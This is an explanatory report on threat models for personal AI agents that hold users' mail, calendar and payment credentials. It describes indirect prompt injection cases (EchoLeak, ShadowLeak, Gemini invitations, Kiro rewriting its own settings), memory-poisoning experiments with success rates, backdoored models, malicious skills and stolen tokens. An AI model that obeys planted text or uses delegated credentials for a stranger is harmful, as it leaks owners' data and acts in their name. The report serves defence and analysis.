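# Personal AI agents as attack targets: threat models for assistants that hold users' credentials

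## What a personal agent holds and why that attracts attackers

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts through a person's own accounts, with some freedom to choose the steps. A chatbot can help draft an email. By contrast, SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* gives the example of an agent that could receive a colleague's message, work out what its owner might want to say, and send the reply. To do this, the agent needs access to its owner's mailbox, and for most errands it also needs access to a calendar, a few shops and a way to pay. Each requires a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a key meant for programs or a browser cookie. The agent's operator, the company or person that runs its software, stores the credentials so that the agent can work while its owner does something else.

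Anyone who takes control of a personal agent can use all the credentials it holds at once. Millions of people trust commercial agents with their mail, bank details or health records. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), doesn't trust any of them with his, although he would love help with his administrative chores.

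### The products and their users

Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026, at first for adults in the United States. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) report on the company's earnings call, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and in the first week Meta had to get its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits. Having set up Muse doesn't mean a user has connected every account, and Meta has given no breakdown of which accounts people link. Zuckerberg named connecting mail and calendars among the popular uses, according to a Ukrainian account of the same call, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

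OpenAI introduced its competing agents, called Dots, at its developer conference in September 2026, each with its own computer in the cloud (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). They were at first part of a $100-a-month plan, but on 2 December OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and, for the first time, to Europe. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), which gives no number of users. Muse and Dots can both reach emails, logins and calendar events (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). When it launched for some US subscribers, a separate ChatGPT feature could link bank, card and investment accounts from more than 12,000 institutions (Gulf News, *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*).

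OpenClaw, by contrast, is free, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. People run it on their own machines with a language model of their choice, so the user is also the operator. By May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. A star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation, so the figure shows interest and isn't comparable to Meta's 10 million. OpenClaw needs keys for the language model, account credentials for each service, and access to local files.

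### One errand, from instruction to purchase

Suppose a user, Maria, has connected her email, calendar, online shop account and payment card to her personal agent. She asks it to order the same running shoes she bought last year and make sure they arrive before her trip.

Pirch and colleagues trace how an OpenClaw-style agent handles a request for a weather forecast, and Maria's errand would follow the same steps. Her message first goes to a gateway, which checks that she is allowed to talk to this agent. Then the harness, the ordinary program around the model, assembles one long text containing the agent's standing instructions, the recent conversation, stored facts about Maria, a description of each tool the agent may use, and finally her request.

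The model receives this text and returns a structured call to search the mailbox for last year's receipt. The model can't open a mailbox, so the harness carries out the call with Maria's mail credential and appends the result to the text. The model then receives the longer text and returns a call to look up the departure date in the calendar. The same process repeats for the shop's page, the right size, the delivery estimate and the basket, and the harness appends one more result to the text each turn.

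A well-designed agent stops at the checkout and waits for approval. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email, and it can pay through Stripe's Link service, which generates a single-use card number. After Maria approves, the agent places the order, adds the delivery date to her calendar, and reports back.

By then the agent has used four credentials. It has also read text that neither Maria nor the operator wrote, which security researchers call untrusted content. The shop wrote the receipt and the product page, strangers wrote the reviews, and the mailbox search could have returned a message from anyone who knows Maria's address.

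### How a user lends access

Maria has given the agent delegated authority, the power to act in her name. How much power it has depends on which of four common methods she used to grant it.

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to share the password. If Maria does this, the agent logs in as her, the service cannot distinguish between them, and the agent can do everything she can. To take the access back, she has to change the password.

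She can also log in herself, inside a browser that the agent controls. The service then leaves a session cookie, a small file that identifies the browser as logged in on later visits. The password may never reach the model, but until the session expires or somebody ends it, it allows nearly everything the password would. Some services require the password again before a sensitive change.

An API key is a long secret string that a service issues so that programs can use the service without a login page. Software developers have used API keys for decades, and every OpenClaw user who rents a commercial model needs one. Keys tend to stay valid for a long time. OpenAI's customers have been able to set an expiry date on a new project key for the company's own models only since 10 September 2026, according to its Latvian release notes, *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026).

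OAuth, the fourth way, is the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons. The operator sends Maria to her mail provider's own page, where she logs in and sees what access the agent is requesting. If she agrees, the provider sends the operator a one-time code, which the operator's software exchanges for a token. The token is a string that lets its holder act within stated limits without the password, and its scope is the list of permitted actions. A connector, the software that links the agent to the mail service, presents the token with each request. Maria can later cancel the token in her mail settings without changing her password.

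OAuth is the best of these for most purposes. Muse users, for instance, can choose whether the agent may only read their mail or also send it. But an OAuth scope usually specifies kinds of action without limiting them to the task at hand. Permission to read mail typically covers all of it, perhaps ten years' worth, even when the agent needs only one receipt. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, therefore recommends short-lived credentials limited to a single task and advises against giving agents long-lived or shared ones, such as API keys and passwords.

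A consumer agent has trouble following that advice, because so many sites are still built for humans with logins. Muse opens a browser and fills in forms. Meta has said that support for the password manager 1Password is coming, so that the agent can use people's existing logins. Its finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to eventually stop navigating sites like humans, Osmonbekov reports, and the company is drafting a protocol for agents with Shopify and Walmart. Until such a protocol is widely used, one agent will often hold several kinds of access at once. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a 2025 agent that already combined a browser, direct API access and connectors. One kind of access can undermine the scopes set on another. If Maria gives the agent a read-only token for her mail but also stays logged in to the same mailbox in the agent's browser, the read-only limit does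 little to restrict the agent.

### The confused deputy

Attackers sometimes steal an agent's tokens and use them directly. They can also leave the credentials in place and get the agent to use them.

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes this problem through an incident at the computer company Tymshare. The company's compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The output overwrote the billing data.

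A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Nobody at Tymshare stole a password or bypassed a permission check. Each check returned the correct result, but none tested on whose behalf the compiler was writing.

Maria's mail provider is in the same position as the operating system, because it sees a valid token and a permitted action. OpenAI gives an example of the same problem with no attacker. A company's invoice agent renews a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that invoices keep going out. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the company never authorised it to enter into a contract.

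Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both names a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would then have written the user's output with the user's own right, and the attempt to write to the billing file would have failed. This works because a compiler can keep track of who supplied each file name, storing the user's in one variable and its own in another.

A language model receives Maria's request, the operator's rules, the receipt and the reviews as one sequence of text, not as separate variables, and computes the next step from the whole sequence. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents of this kind, including one built with security as its main goal, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into a single context. The harness adds its safety rules to the same context, so later text can override them. Prompt injection means placing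 instructions in what a model reads so that it follows them. When it succeeds against an agent, the result is hijacking, in which the agent uses its delegated authority for the attacker's purpose.

This problem resembles one from the 2000s, when attackers routinely typed database commands into web forms and sites executed them. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Today's language models have no equally clean separation. Developers label the parts of the text and train models to give the owner's words more weight than a web page's. This makes hijacking rarer, but it doesn't guarantee, as the database fix does, that data will never be treated as a command.

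Meta keeps passwords and payment details in storage where Muse can use them without seeing them. This is a good defence against an attacker who wants to steal a password. It does less against a confused deputy attack, where the attacker only needs to get the agent to use the password, because the storage is designed to allow that use.

### What concentration changes

Putting many accounts behind one agent is not clearly worse than keeping them separate. If Maria has twenty accounts of equal value, each with an independent 1% chance of loss in a year, her expected loss is the same as with an agent that holds all twenty and has a 1% chance of losing them all. The difference is that any loss through the agent would take every account.

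| | Twenty separate accounts | One agent with all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 0.2 accounts | 0.2 accounts |
| Chance of losing at least one | 18.2% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all twenty | 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> | 1 in 100 |
| Attacker's gain from one success | 1 account | 20 accounts |

The expected loss is the same, at 20 × 1% × 1 on the left and 1% × 20 on the right. Maria has fewer bad years with the agent, but she takes on a real chance of losing everything at once, which most people would mind more than twenty scattered losses. Someone who loses only a shop account can sort it out by email, but losing the mailbox and the card as well leaves them no way to do so.

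The last row is a bigger problem for the comparison, because it undermines the assumption that both risks are 1%. Suppose an account is worth $50 to a thief. At a 1% success rate, an attempt on one account is profitable only if it costs less than 50 cents, while an attempt on the agent is profitable at anything up to $10. Attackers can therefore spend twenty times as much on each attempt, and the extra effort tends to raise the success rate. If it rises to 3%, Maria's expected loss is 0.6 accounts, three times what it was.

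The agent also rarely replaces the existing ways to log in. Maria's twenty accounts keep their own login pages, each with a 1% risk, and the agent adds another route to each account, also with a 1% risk. Each account then has a 1.99% chance of loss (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), and the expected number of lost accounts roughly doubles, to 0.398.

However, concentration alone is a weak argument against personal agents, because the twenty accounts were never really independent. Most services send password-reset links to the owner's email address, so whoever controls Maria's mailbox can take over many of the others. If the mailbox gives access to all nineteen other accounts, her chance of losing everything was already about 1% before she installed an agent. Password managers concentrate access even more openly, and security experts still recommend them.

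A personal agent attracts attackers mainly because it holds credentials and also acts on text written by strangers. A password manager stores credentials but does not act on messages, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the software or fool its owner. A mail program receives messages from strangers, but it displays them to a person, who decides what to do. An agent reads such messages and acts partly on what they say, so an attacker may only need to send an email.

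Sending email also costs very little, and millions of people use copies of the same few agents. If a message hijacked only one agent in 10,000 (an invented rate), sending it to the owners of 10 million agents would still hijack 1,000 of them. A con artist has to persuade each victim separately, but an attacker who finds wording that works on one copy of a model has some reason to expect it to work on others.

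### A threat model for one user

Whether this should worry Maria depends on her set-up, and a threat model is the usual tool for working that out. It is a structured description of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and how. OpenAI advises that a useful threat model connects the task the user authorised, the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority it can exercise. For a personal agent, it helps to separate six parts: assets (what is worth protecting), adversaries (who might want it), entry points (where an adversary's text or code can get in), authority (what the agent can do), boundaries (what limits the agent from outside the model) and effects (what harm results). Maria's threat model might look like this.

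| Part | Maria's agent |
|---|---|
| Assets | Years of private mail, her calendar and so her whereabouts, her home address and order history, money on the card, her good name with the people she writes to |
| Adversaries | Fraudsters who write to many people at once; a dishonest seller; a maker of agent add-ons; someone who knows her and holds a grudge |
| Entry points | Incoming mail, calendar invitations, product pages and reviews, add-ons, the agent's stored memory, the operator's own servers |
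| Authority | Read and send mail, read and change the calendar, use the shop account, pay by card, open any website |
| Boundaries | Token scopes, approval before sending and paying, one-time card numbers, the shop's and the bank's own fraud checks |
| Effects | Private data in a stranger's hands, purchases she didn't want, messages in her name, deleted or false records |

The last row is based on the harms that Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* attributes to prompt injection: private data taken out, actions forced in the user's name, and disruption. The boundaries row needs the most scrutiny. An instruction never to share private mail doesn't belong there, because it is text for the model and an attacker's text competes with it. Real boundaries can be in several places. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) sorts security practices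 by layer, from the model itself through guardrails and system architecture to the harness and the tools.

A table like this describes a risk but not its size. OpenAI proposes three measures of size in the same guide, which were written for companies but are also well suited to personal agents.

An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Maria's agent has a very large one because it can access her whole mailbox, including old tax letters and any reset links that arrive, and can reach the entire web through an open browser.

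The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. Requiring approval before payment prevents most unwanted purchases if Maria reads what she approves, and a one-time card number prevents later charges to her real card. Neither control limits what the agent can read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can stop a reply from being sent, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and could still disclose them by another permitted path. Maria's agent could do this through the browser, because it needs approval to send a letter but perhaps none to enter the same text in a web form.

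The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome that the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For Maria this is probably the disclosure of her private mail, which no refund can reverse. Small changes in her settings can greatly change this maximum. If she tires of approving purchases and waives approval for those under $100, the agent can still spend more than $100 by making several, unless something also limits their number. If she confines the browser to the shop's own site and makes mail read-only, a hijacked agent has very few places to send what it reads, and the worst it could do on its own might be to ruin her calendar. But it also could no longer compare prices at other shops or answer her mail, which is much of what she wanted it for.

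## Attacks through what the agent reads and remembers

Maria's agent reads text from strangers on almost every errand, so an attacker can try to hijack it by writing some of that text. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, instructions reach the model through untrusted content such as an email or a web page.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, when people were overriding developers' instructions by typing text into AI applications. The attacker was usually the user, so the victim was mostly the developer. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead put instructions in material that a model retrieves while working for somebody else. They listed data theft, self-spreading messages and unauthorised calls to other software among the possible results. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) still treats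 that list as the field's reference framework.

### Four conditions

Suppose a dishonest seller wants the old tax letters in Maria's mailbox. For an email to get them for him, four things have to be true:

- He can put text where the agent will read it.
- The model treats his text as an instruction.
- The agent has the authority to find and open the letters.
- Some path leads from the agent back to him.

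If any one of these is missing, he gets nothing. An agent that reads mail only from people in Maria's address book never reads his message. If the model summarises the message instead of following it, Maria is left with an odd email. If the agent's token covers only her calendar, the agent can't open her letters even if it follows his instructions. And an agent that can't send anything or load anything from outside might collect the letters into a summary, but only Maria would see it.

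A seller needs the path back to steal from her, but could wreck her calendar without it, because deleting the entries does the harm by itself.

In 2025 Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read its owner's private data, also takes in text from strangers, and has some means of passing information to the outside. An attack also requires the model to follow instructions in that content, which his list leaves out but a cautious designer has to assume will happen. Ordinary software can remove any of the three listed conditions by denying a permission, blocking a message or refusing a connection.

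In practice it is hard to remove a condition completely. Even opening a web page gives the agent a way to send data out, because the request carries information to the site's owner. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists a proof of concept that got Claude to leak personal details from its memory just by following links.

### Mail

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all four conditions. Researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 that one email from outside could make Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, disclose a company's internal data. The employee who received the email didn't have to open it or click on anything (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). It sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieved it alongside internal documents. Copilot could read every email and file that the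 employee could. The employee's own software sent the data out in a request it made automatically while displaying the answer.

Microsoft already had three defenses against this kind of attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy blocked requests to unapproved sites. The researchers got past all three. The browser policy failed because it trusted a Microsoft service that could pass the request on.

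Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it the next month as CVE-2025-32711. The company knew of no attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral describe later changes that strip some links and images from incoming mail, and options that reportedly keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. Excluding those messages stops attackers from using them to reach Copilot, but it also stops Copilot from helping with them.

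Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a deployed AI product. That is debatable, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. In both attacks an email made Copilot search the inbox, but in the earlier one the data left only if the user clicked a link, while EchoLeak needed no click.

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature had a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, when users connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make Deep Research search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might show no trace of it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, again with no evidence of a campaign against real users. Maria's agent also runs on its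 operator's computers, so she would be equally unlikely to notice a leak by checking her own laptop.

### Calendars, documents and web pages

A calendar invitation is a message from another person, and many calendars show it before the recipient accepts it. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used invitations, emails and shared documents to attack Google's assistant Gemini. They demonstrated 14 attacks of five kinds against Gemini's web and mobile versions and Google Assistant.

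Some of these attacks used other applications on the user's phone. Because Gemini could open these applications, a hijacked Gemini could start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or send data out through the browser. Other attacks affected the user's physical surroundings. Google added mitigations after the researchers reported the attacks.

The study gives a rating of high or critical to 73% of the risks it identified. This figure reflects the researchers' judgement of how bad and how feasible each threat was, not how often attacks succeeded. They adapted a risk-scoring method from the car industry and applied it to threats they had selected themselves.

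Users often have good reason to trust a shared document, perhaps because a colleague created it. But anyone with editing rights can add text to it, and the agent reads all of it.

Web pages give an attacker the largest audience, since anyone can publish one. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got past the guardrails of several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. Another firm, Intezer, attacked Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, with web page text too small for a person to see. Kiro rewrote its own settings and connected to a server that the attacker controlled, with the developer's privileges. Amazon has since fixed this. Because Kiro could change its own configuration, a limit recorded in the same settings file would have been little protection.

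### Tool results and other agents

Tools return both outside content, such as search results, and information that the software itself supplies, such as a sender's name. Adversa AI summarises a July 2026 paper on attacks that disguise instructions as the second kind, which is more trusted. The attacks worked against four products, including OpenAI's Codex and Claude's browser extension. Labelling web pages and emails as untrusted does little to stop them, because the planted text appears to come from the software.

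Another agent can also be a source of untrusted content. In experiments described in the same digest, agents carried out harmful tasks when the request said another agent had already approved them. If a shop's sales agent told Maria's agent that she had agreed to a more expensive pair of shoes, her agent would need a way to check that claim with Maria or against a record of what she had approved.

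### The July 2026 reports

Within about ten days in July 2026, four teams published research on the security of AI agents. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) presented their findings as a single flaw. Adversa AI went further and wrote that the attackers got in each time through content the agent read, but that describes only one of the four findings well.

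The security firm Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, because it accepted clicks generated by software as if the user had made them. A malicious extension could therefore get Claude to read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. It couldn't give Claude its own instructions, because Anthropic had restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks after an earlier flaw. The victim also had to have installed the malicious extension, and had to approve the reading unless they had turned on "Act without asking".

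Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying an earlier one already covered it. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension and found the flaw still unpatched as of 14 July, eight releases after the version Manifold had first reported. In September, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed that a malicious extension could take over five browser assistants, again including Claude's. Google and Microsoft issued patches, according to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026).

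Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep tampered with a model that anyone can download. With ten training examples, about an hour and less than £75, they made it write code containing a hidden security hole. David Kaplan of the firm Origin built a model that steals data through an email tool. Attackers don't need to get outside text to an agent running such a model while it works, because the malicious behavior is already in the model. This mainly affects OpenClaw users, who choose their own models. They can't fix a compromised model with a patch and have to replace it, but Paxton-Fear complains that they have almost no way to tell which models need replacing.

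The security firm PromptArmor counted changes to the connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found that 931 of 2,517 had changed within six weeks. Vendors had added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. Someone who approves a connector may, a few months later, have an agent with considerably more authority than they agreed to.

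*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on OpenClaw and similar personal agents in which an email planted a false memory. The researchers said they would report it to the agents' developers. A single patch is unlikely to be enough, because these agents are meant to save useful information from email.

### Why a poisoned memory lasts

Most injected instructions stop working when the session ends, because the harness assembles the model's text afresh for each session and an email that no longer appears in it has no further effect. But personal agents also keep notes between sessions so that they can remember details such as Maria's shoe size. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in those notes.

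*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how an assistant for mail and calendar stores and uses memories. After an interaction, the agent saves a summary, a few extracted facts, a record of steps that worked, or the original text, depending on its design. When the user later asks for something, the agent retrieves whatever memories seem relevant and adds them to the model's input.

By then the note may no longer show who sent the original text. The agent can treat a sentence from a stranger's email as a fact about Maria, and deleting the email doesn't delete the note. The four conditions also no longer have to hold at the same time. The agent might read the email when it can't make payments, then act on the note three weeks later when Maria asks it to settle a bill. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security firm Forcepoint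 describes a similar delay, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that the agent uses weeks later in an unrelated task.

It is less clear how easily a stranger can write to an agent's memory. Gadgil and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and rarely got outside text to overwrite the agents' memory files. When the researchers put harmful instructions into those files directly, the instructions affected later behaviour, but the effect varied a lot by model and goal.

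Zhang and colleagues had far more success with email. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it and acted on it in a later session. When OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 checked its inbox unattended, 87.5% of 56 test emails met all three conditions.

The difference is probably mostly due to effort. Zhang and colleagues also tried five types of hand-written attack, and all of them failed completely against both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They got high success rates on both models only after they trained a small model to write the emails. Gadgil and colleagues made only a first exploratory attempt, on files that the agents seem to treat as privileged. So a casual attacker will probably fail, but one who prepares on a copy of the agent may well succeed. The 87.5% figure comes from experiments that start with the email already in the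 inbox. The Next Web describes a test in which the mail passed ordinary spam filters, but some real messages would never reach the inbox.

When the user asked OpenClaw to report what it had checked and done, completely successful attacks fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it usually revealed that it had done so. Someone still has to read the report and then find and remove the note, and nobody is reading when the agent checks the mail overnight.

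### "Your Agent, Their Asset"

In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (April 2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues measured what an attacker gains once the false material is in place. They ran a live copy of OpenClaw on a Mac Mini, with working connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files, and sent it messages through the chat app Telegram.

What OpenClaw stores can be divided into three kinds. *Knowledge* is what it has learned, such as facts and its owner's habits. *Identity* covers its character, its operating rules and its owner's profile. *Capability* is its skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions and sometimes scripts. A false entry under knowledge, such as a record that the owner regularly refunds customers in bulk, can make a dangerous action look routine. A false entry under identity changes whom the agent trusts, for instance by listing an attacker's address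 as the owner's backup location. A poisoned skill can run code that the model never reads.

The researchers wrote 12 attack scenarios. Six involved leaking private data, including a passport scan, a psychiatric evaluation and the keys to the owner's accounts. The other six involved damage that is hard or impossible to undo, such as cancelling subscriptions, permanently deleting email or ending a contract in the owner's name. In most cases, they planted false material in one session, then sent an ordinary-sounding request related to it in a later one. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking first, and they counted a refusal, a question or any other delay as a defence.

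Each of four models went through 88 cases, 12 without poisoning and 76 with it, and the researchers repeated the whole set five times. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Poisoned material | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
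| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

The agent took the harmful action about a quarter of the time even when nothing had been planted. Poisoning any one kind of stored material raised the average rate to between 64% and 74%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the design of the agent and not in particular models, because all four did worse after poisoning. The table only partly supports this. With a poisoned identity, Opus 4.6 failed in 33.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 85.4%, so the choice of model matters a lot. The argument is much stronger for skills that contain scripts. Opus 4.6 acted on harmful written instructions in a skill only 3.3% of the time, but harmful scripts succeeded every time because the model hadn't read them and so couldn't refuse to run them.

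These figures measure how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has found a way in, because the researchers told the agent what to record or installed the skill themselves. A real attacker would first have to find that way in, and the owner would later have to make a suitable request, so the overall success rate would be lower.

The sample is also small, with one installation and 12 scenarios that people experienced in attacking OpenClaw designed by hand. Each model had only 60 runs without poisoning, so the 10.0% for Opus 4.6 means six harmful actions. The researchers owned all the accounts and ran Stripe in test mode, so there was no real owner who might have noticed something odd. Still, attacks succeeded more often against the poisoned agent in all 12 comparisons, usually by a wide margin, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers didn't test poisoning several kinds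 of material at once, which might work even better.

Three defences were tested on Sonnet 4.5, the model on which attacks succeeded most often. Adding facts about risk to the agent's memory helped somewhat, and adding safety rules to its identity files helped less. The most effective defence was a security skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before acting. It cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 17.5% for poisoned knowledge and from 85.4% to 9.2% for poisoned identity. For poisoned skills, the rate fell only from 88.5% to 63.8%, because scripts run without the checklist being applied. The security skill also had to be loaded at the start of every session, because the agent didn't use it otherwise. Any question to the owner counts as a defence, so an agent that asks about everything scores well on this measure.

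A further defence told all four models to wait for the owner's approval before changing their knowledge or identity files. On average, the share of harmful changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to 13.2% at best. Wang and colleagues see a basic trade-off between learning and safety. Their test may overstate it, because updates still waiting for approval presumably counted as blocked, and a real owner could have approved the legitimate ones. But Maria would then have to review every note herself, and a false delivery address from a stranger's email might look just like a real one.

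## Attacks on credentials, add-ons and apps

An attack through email or memory fails if the model ignores the planted text. Attackers can avoid that risk by attacking the parts around the model, such as the stored credentials, the app, the add-ons and the operator's servers. Training models to resist injection does little to stop these attacks because they don't require fooling the model.

### Stolen tokens

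Tokens and session cookies generally work for whoever holds them. When Maria connected her mailbox, the mail provider checked her password and perhaps a code from her phone. It doesn't repeat those checks each time the agent fetches a message, because the token shows that she has already passed them. A thief who copies the token also skips those checks. The original keeps working, so Maria may notice nothing, and changing her password may not shut the thief out, because some services keep existing tokens valid until the owner cancels them.

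The thief also bypasses the agent's own safeguards. Maria's agent asks her before it sends an email, but the agent's software enforces that rule and the mail provider doesn't. If the token's scope includes sending, the thief can send email without her approval. Only the service's limits still apply, such as the token's scope, its expiry date and any fraud checks. A short expiry may not keep the thief out for long, because many services also issue a longer-lived token for obtaining new ones, and the thief may get both.

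Criminals were using malware to steal credentials before personal agents existed. In *Byteing Back*, the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle (2024) describes "stealers", programs that take passwords, browser cookies and other sensitive data, and rarely stay on the machine afterwards. An agent can give these programs more to steal. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) quotes a Reddit user's complaint that OpenClaw keeps logins, bank tokens and keys "in basic text files". *ASTELD* (2026), which uses OpenClaw as a case study, mentions a harmless-looking weather add-on that stole API keys from the agent's configuration file.

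An agent can leak keys without any malware. Akhond and colleagues reconstruct such a case, based on a user's report, with dummy secrets. The user asks OpenClaw to find a fault in a software project, and the agent reads the project's configuration files, which contain keys. The keys are then in the model's context and can appear in its answer. If the model runs on another company's servers, the keys have also left the user's computer.

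### The flaw in Muse's Mac app

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on 17 September 2026. With the user's permission, it can access local files, messages, notes and the calendar. Four days later, Wardle showed that malware already on a Mac could take control of Muse.

The Meta Muse app had an undocumented setting that determined where it sent dictated requests, according to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026). Any program running under the user's account could change this setting without special permission. Muse would then send the attacker the user's dictation and the token for the user's Muse account. The attacker could add instructions that Muse trusted, and could use the token to read the account's chat history and control the agent directly.

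People can sign in to one Muse account on several devices, so Wardle could also use the token to give orders to Muse on his own iPhone. The agent reported the phone's exact location, scanned for nearby Bluetooth devices and listed the smart-home commands it could send. In his tests, it drafted messages but didn't send them on its own. Still, an attacker with malware on the Mac could get information from a phone that the malware had never infected.

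macOS normally stops one app from reading another's files or saved logins, or using its microphone and camera. Wardle's attack didn't defeat the protection around saved logins, because Muse sent out its own token. It also didn't break into Meta's cloud. Like the compiler at Tymshare, Muse was a confused deputy. Wardle warned that security software might not notice, since the commands came from a normal signed app, and he urged people not to install Muse.

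Wardle hadn't told Meta before he published. He said he wanted users to understand the risk, and that full disclosure is often the fastest way to get such bugs fixed. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Meta fixed the bug within a day by removing the setting from the released app, and that Wardle confirmed the patch. Removing the setting doesn't cancel a token that somebody has already copied, so the token has to be revoked separately.

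Meta disputed how serious the flaw was. *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent* (Qureshi, 2026) quotes David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs calling it "a local privilege escalation attack, not a remote exploit". The attacker needed malicious code already running under the user's account to gain further access. Singleton concluded that the practical risk was "quite low". Wardle replied that a remote attacker could get that code running with a ClickFix trick, which persuades the user to run a single command.

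Criminals use such tricks on people installing AI software. Huntress's *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* describes an attacker who paid Google to show a link above Anthropic's site when people searched for how to install Claude. The link led to malware, and the attacker didn't need to exploit any software flaw. So the Muse flaw is accurately called "local", but that is weak evidence that the risk was low.

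Singleton's better argument is that malware can already do a lot without Muse. If Maria's Mac is infected and her browser is logged in to her mailbox, a stealer may be able to take the session cookie and read her mail. The flaw adds the most risk when a user has connected Muse to accounts or devices that the attacker couldn't reach from the Mac. A stolen Muse token could also keep working after Maria cleans the Mac, unless someone revokes it.

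### Malicious add-ons

Users can also install the attacker's software themselves. OpenClaw users get many of their agents' skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026, publishing a skill there took only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. This made it easy for attackers to run a campaign that security researchers call ClawHavoc. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings.

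They also wrote descriptions for the agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that overly broad descriptions made malicious skills activate across many kinds of task. This works because the model chooses tools by their descriptions. Mail and calendar connectors have the same weakness when someone else writes their tool descriptions. A seller who got Maria to install a "shopping helper" could describe it as the right tool for every purchase, and her agent might then use it for orders at other shops.

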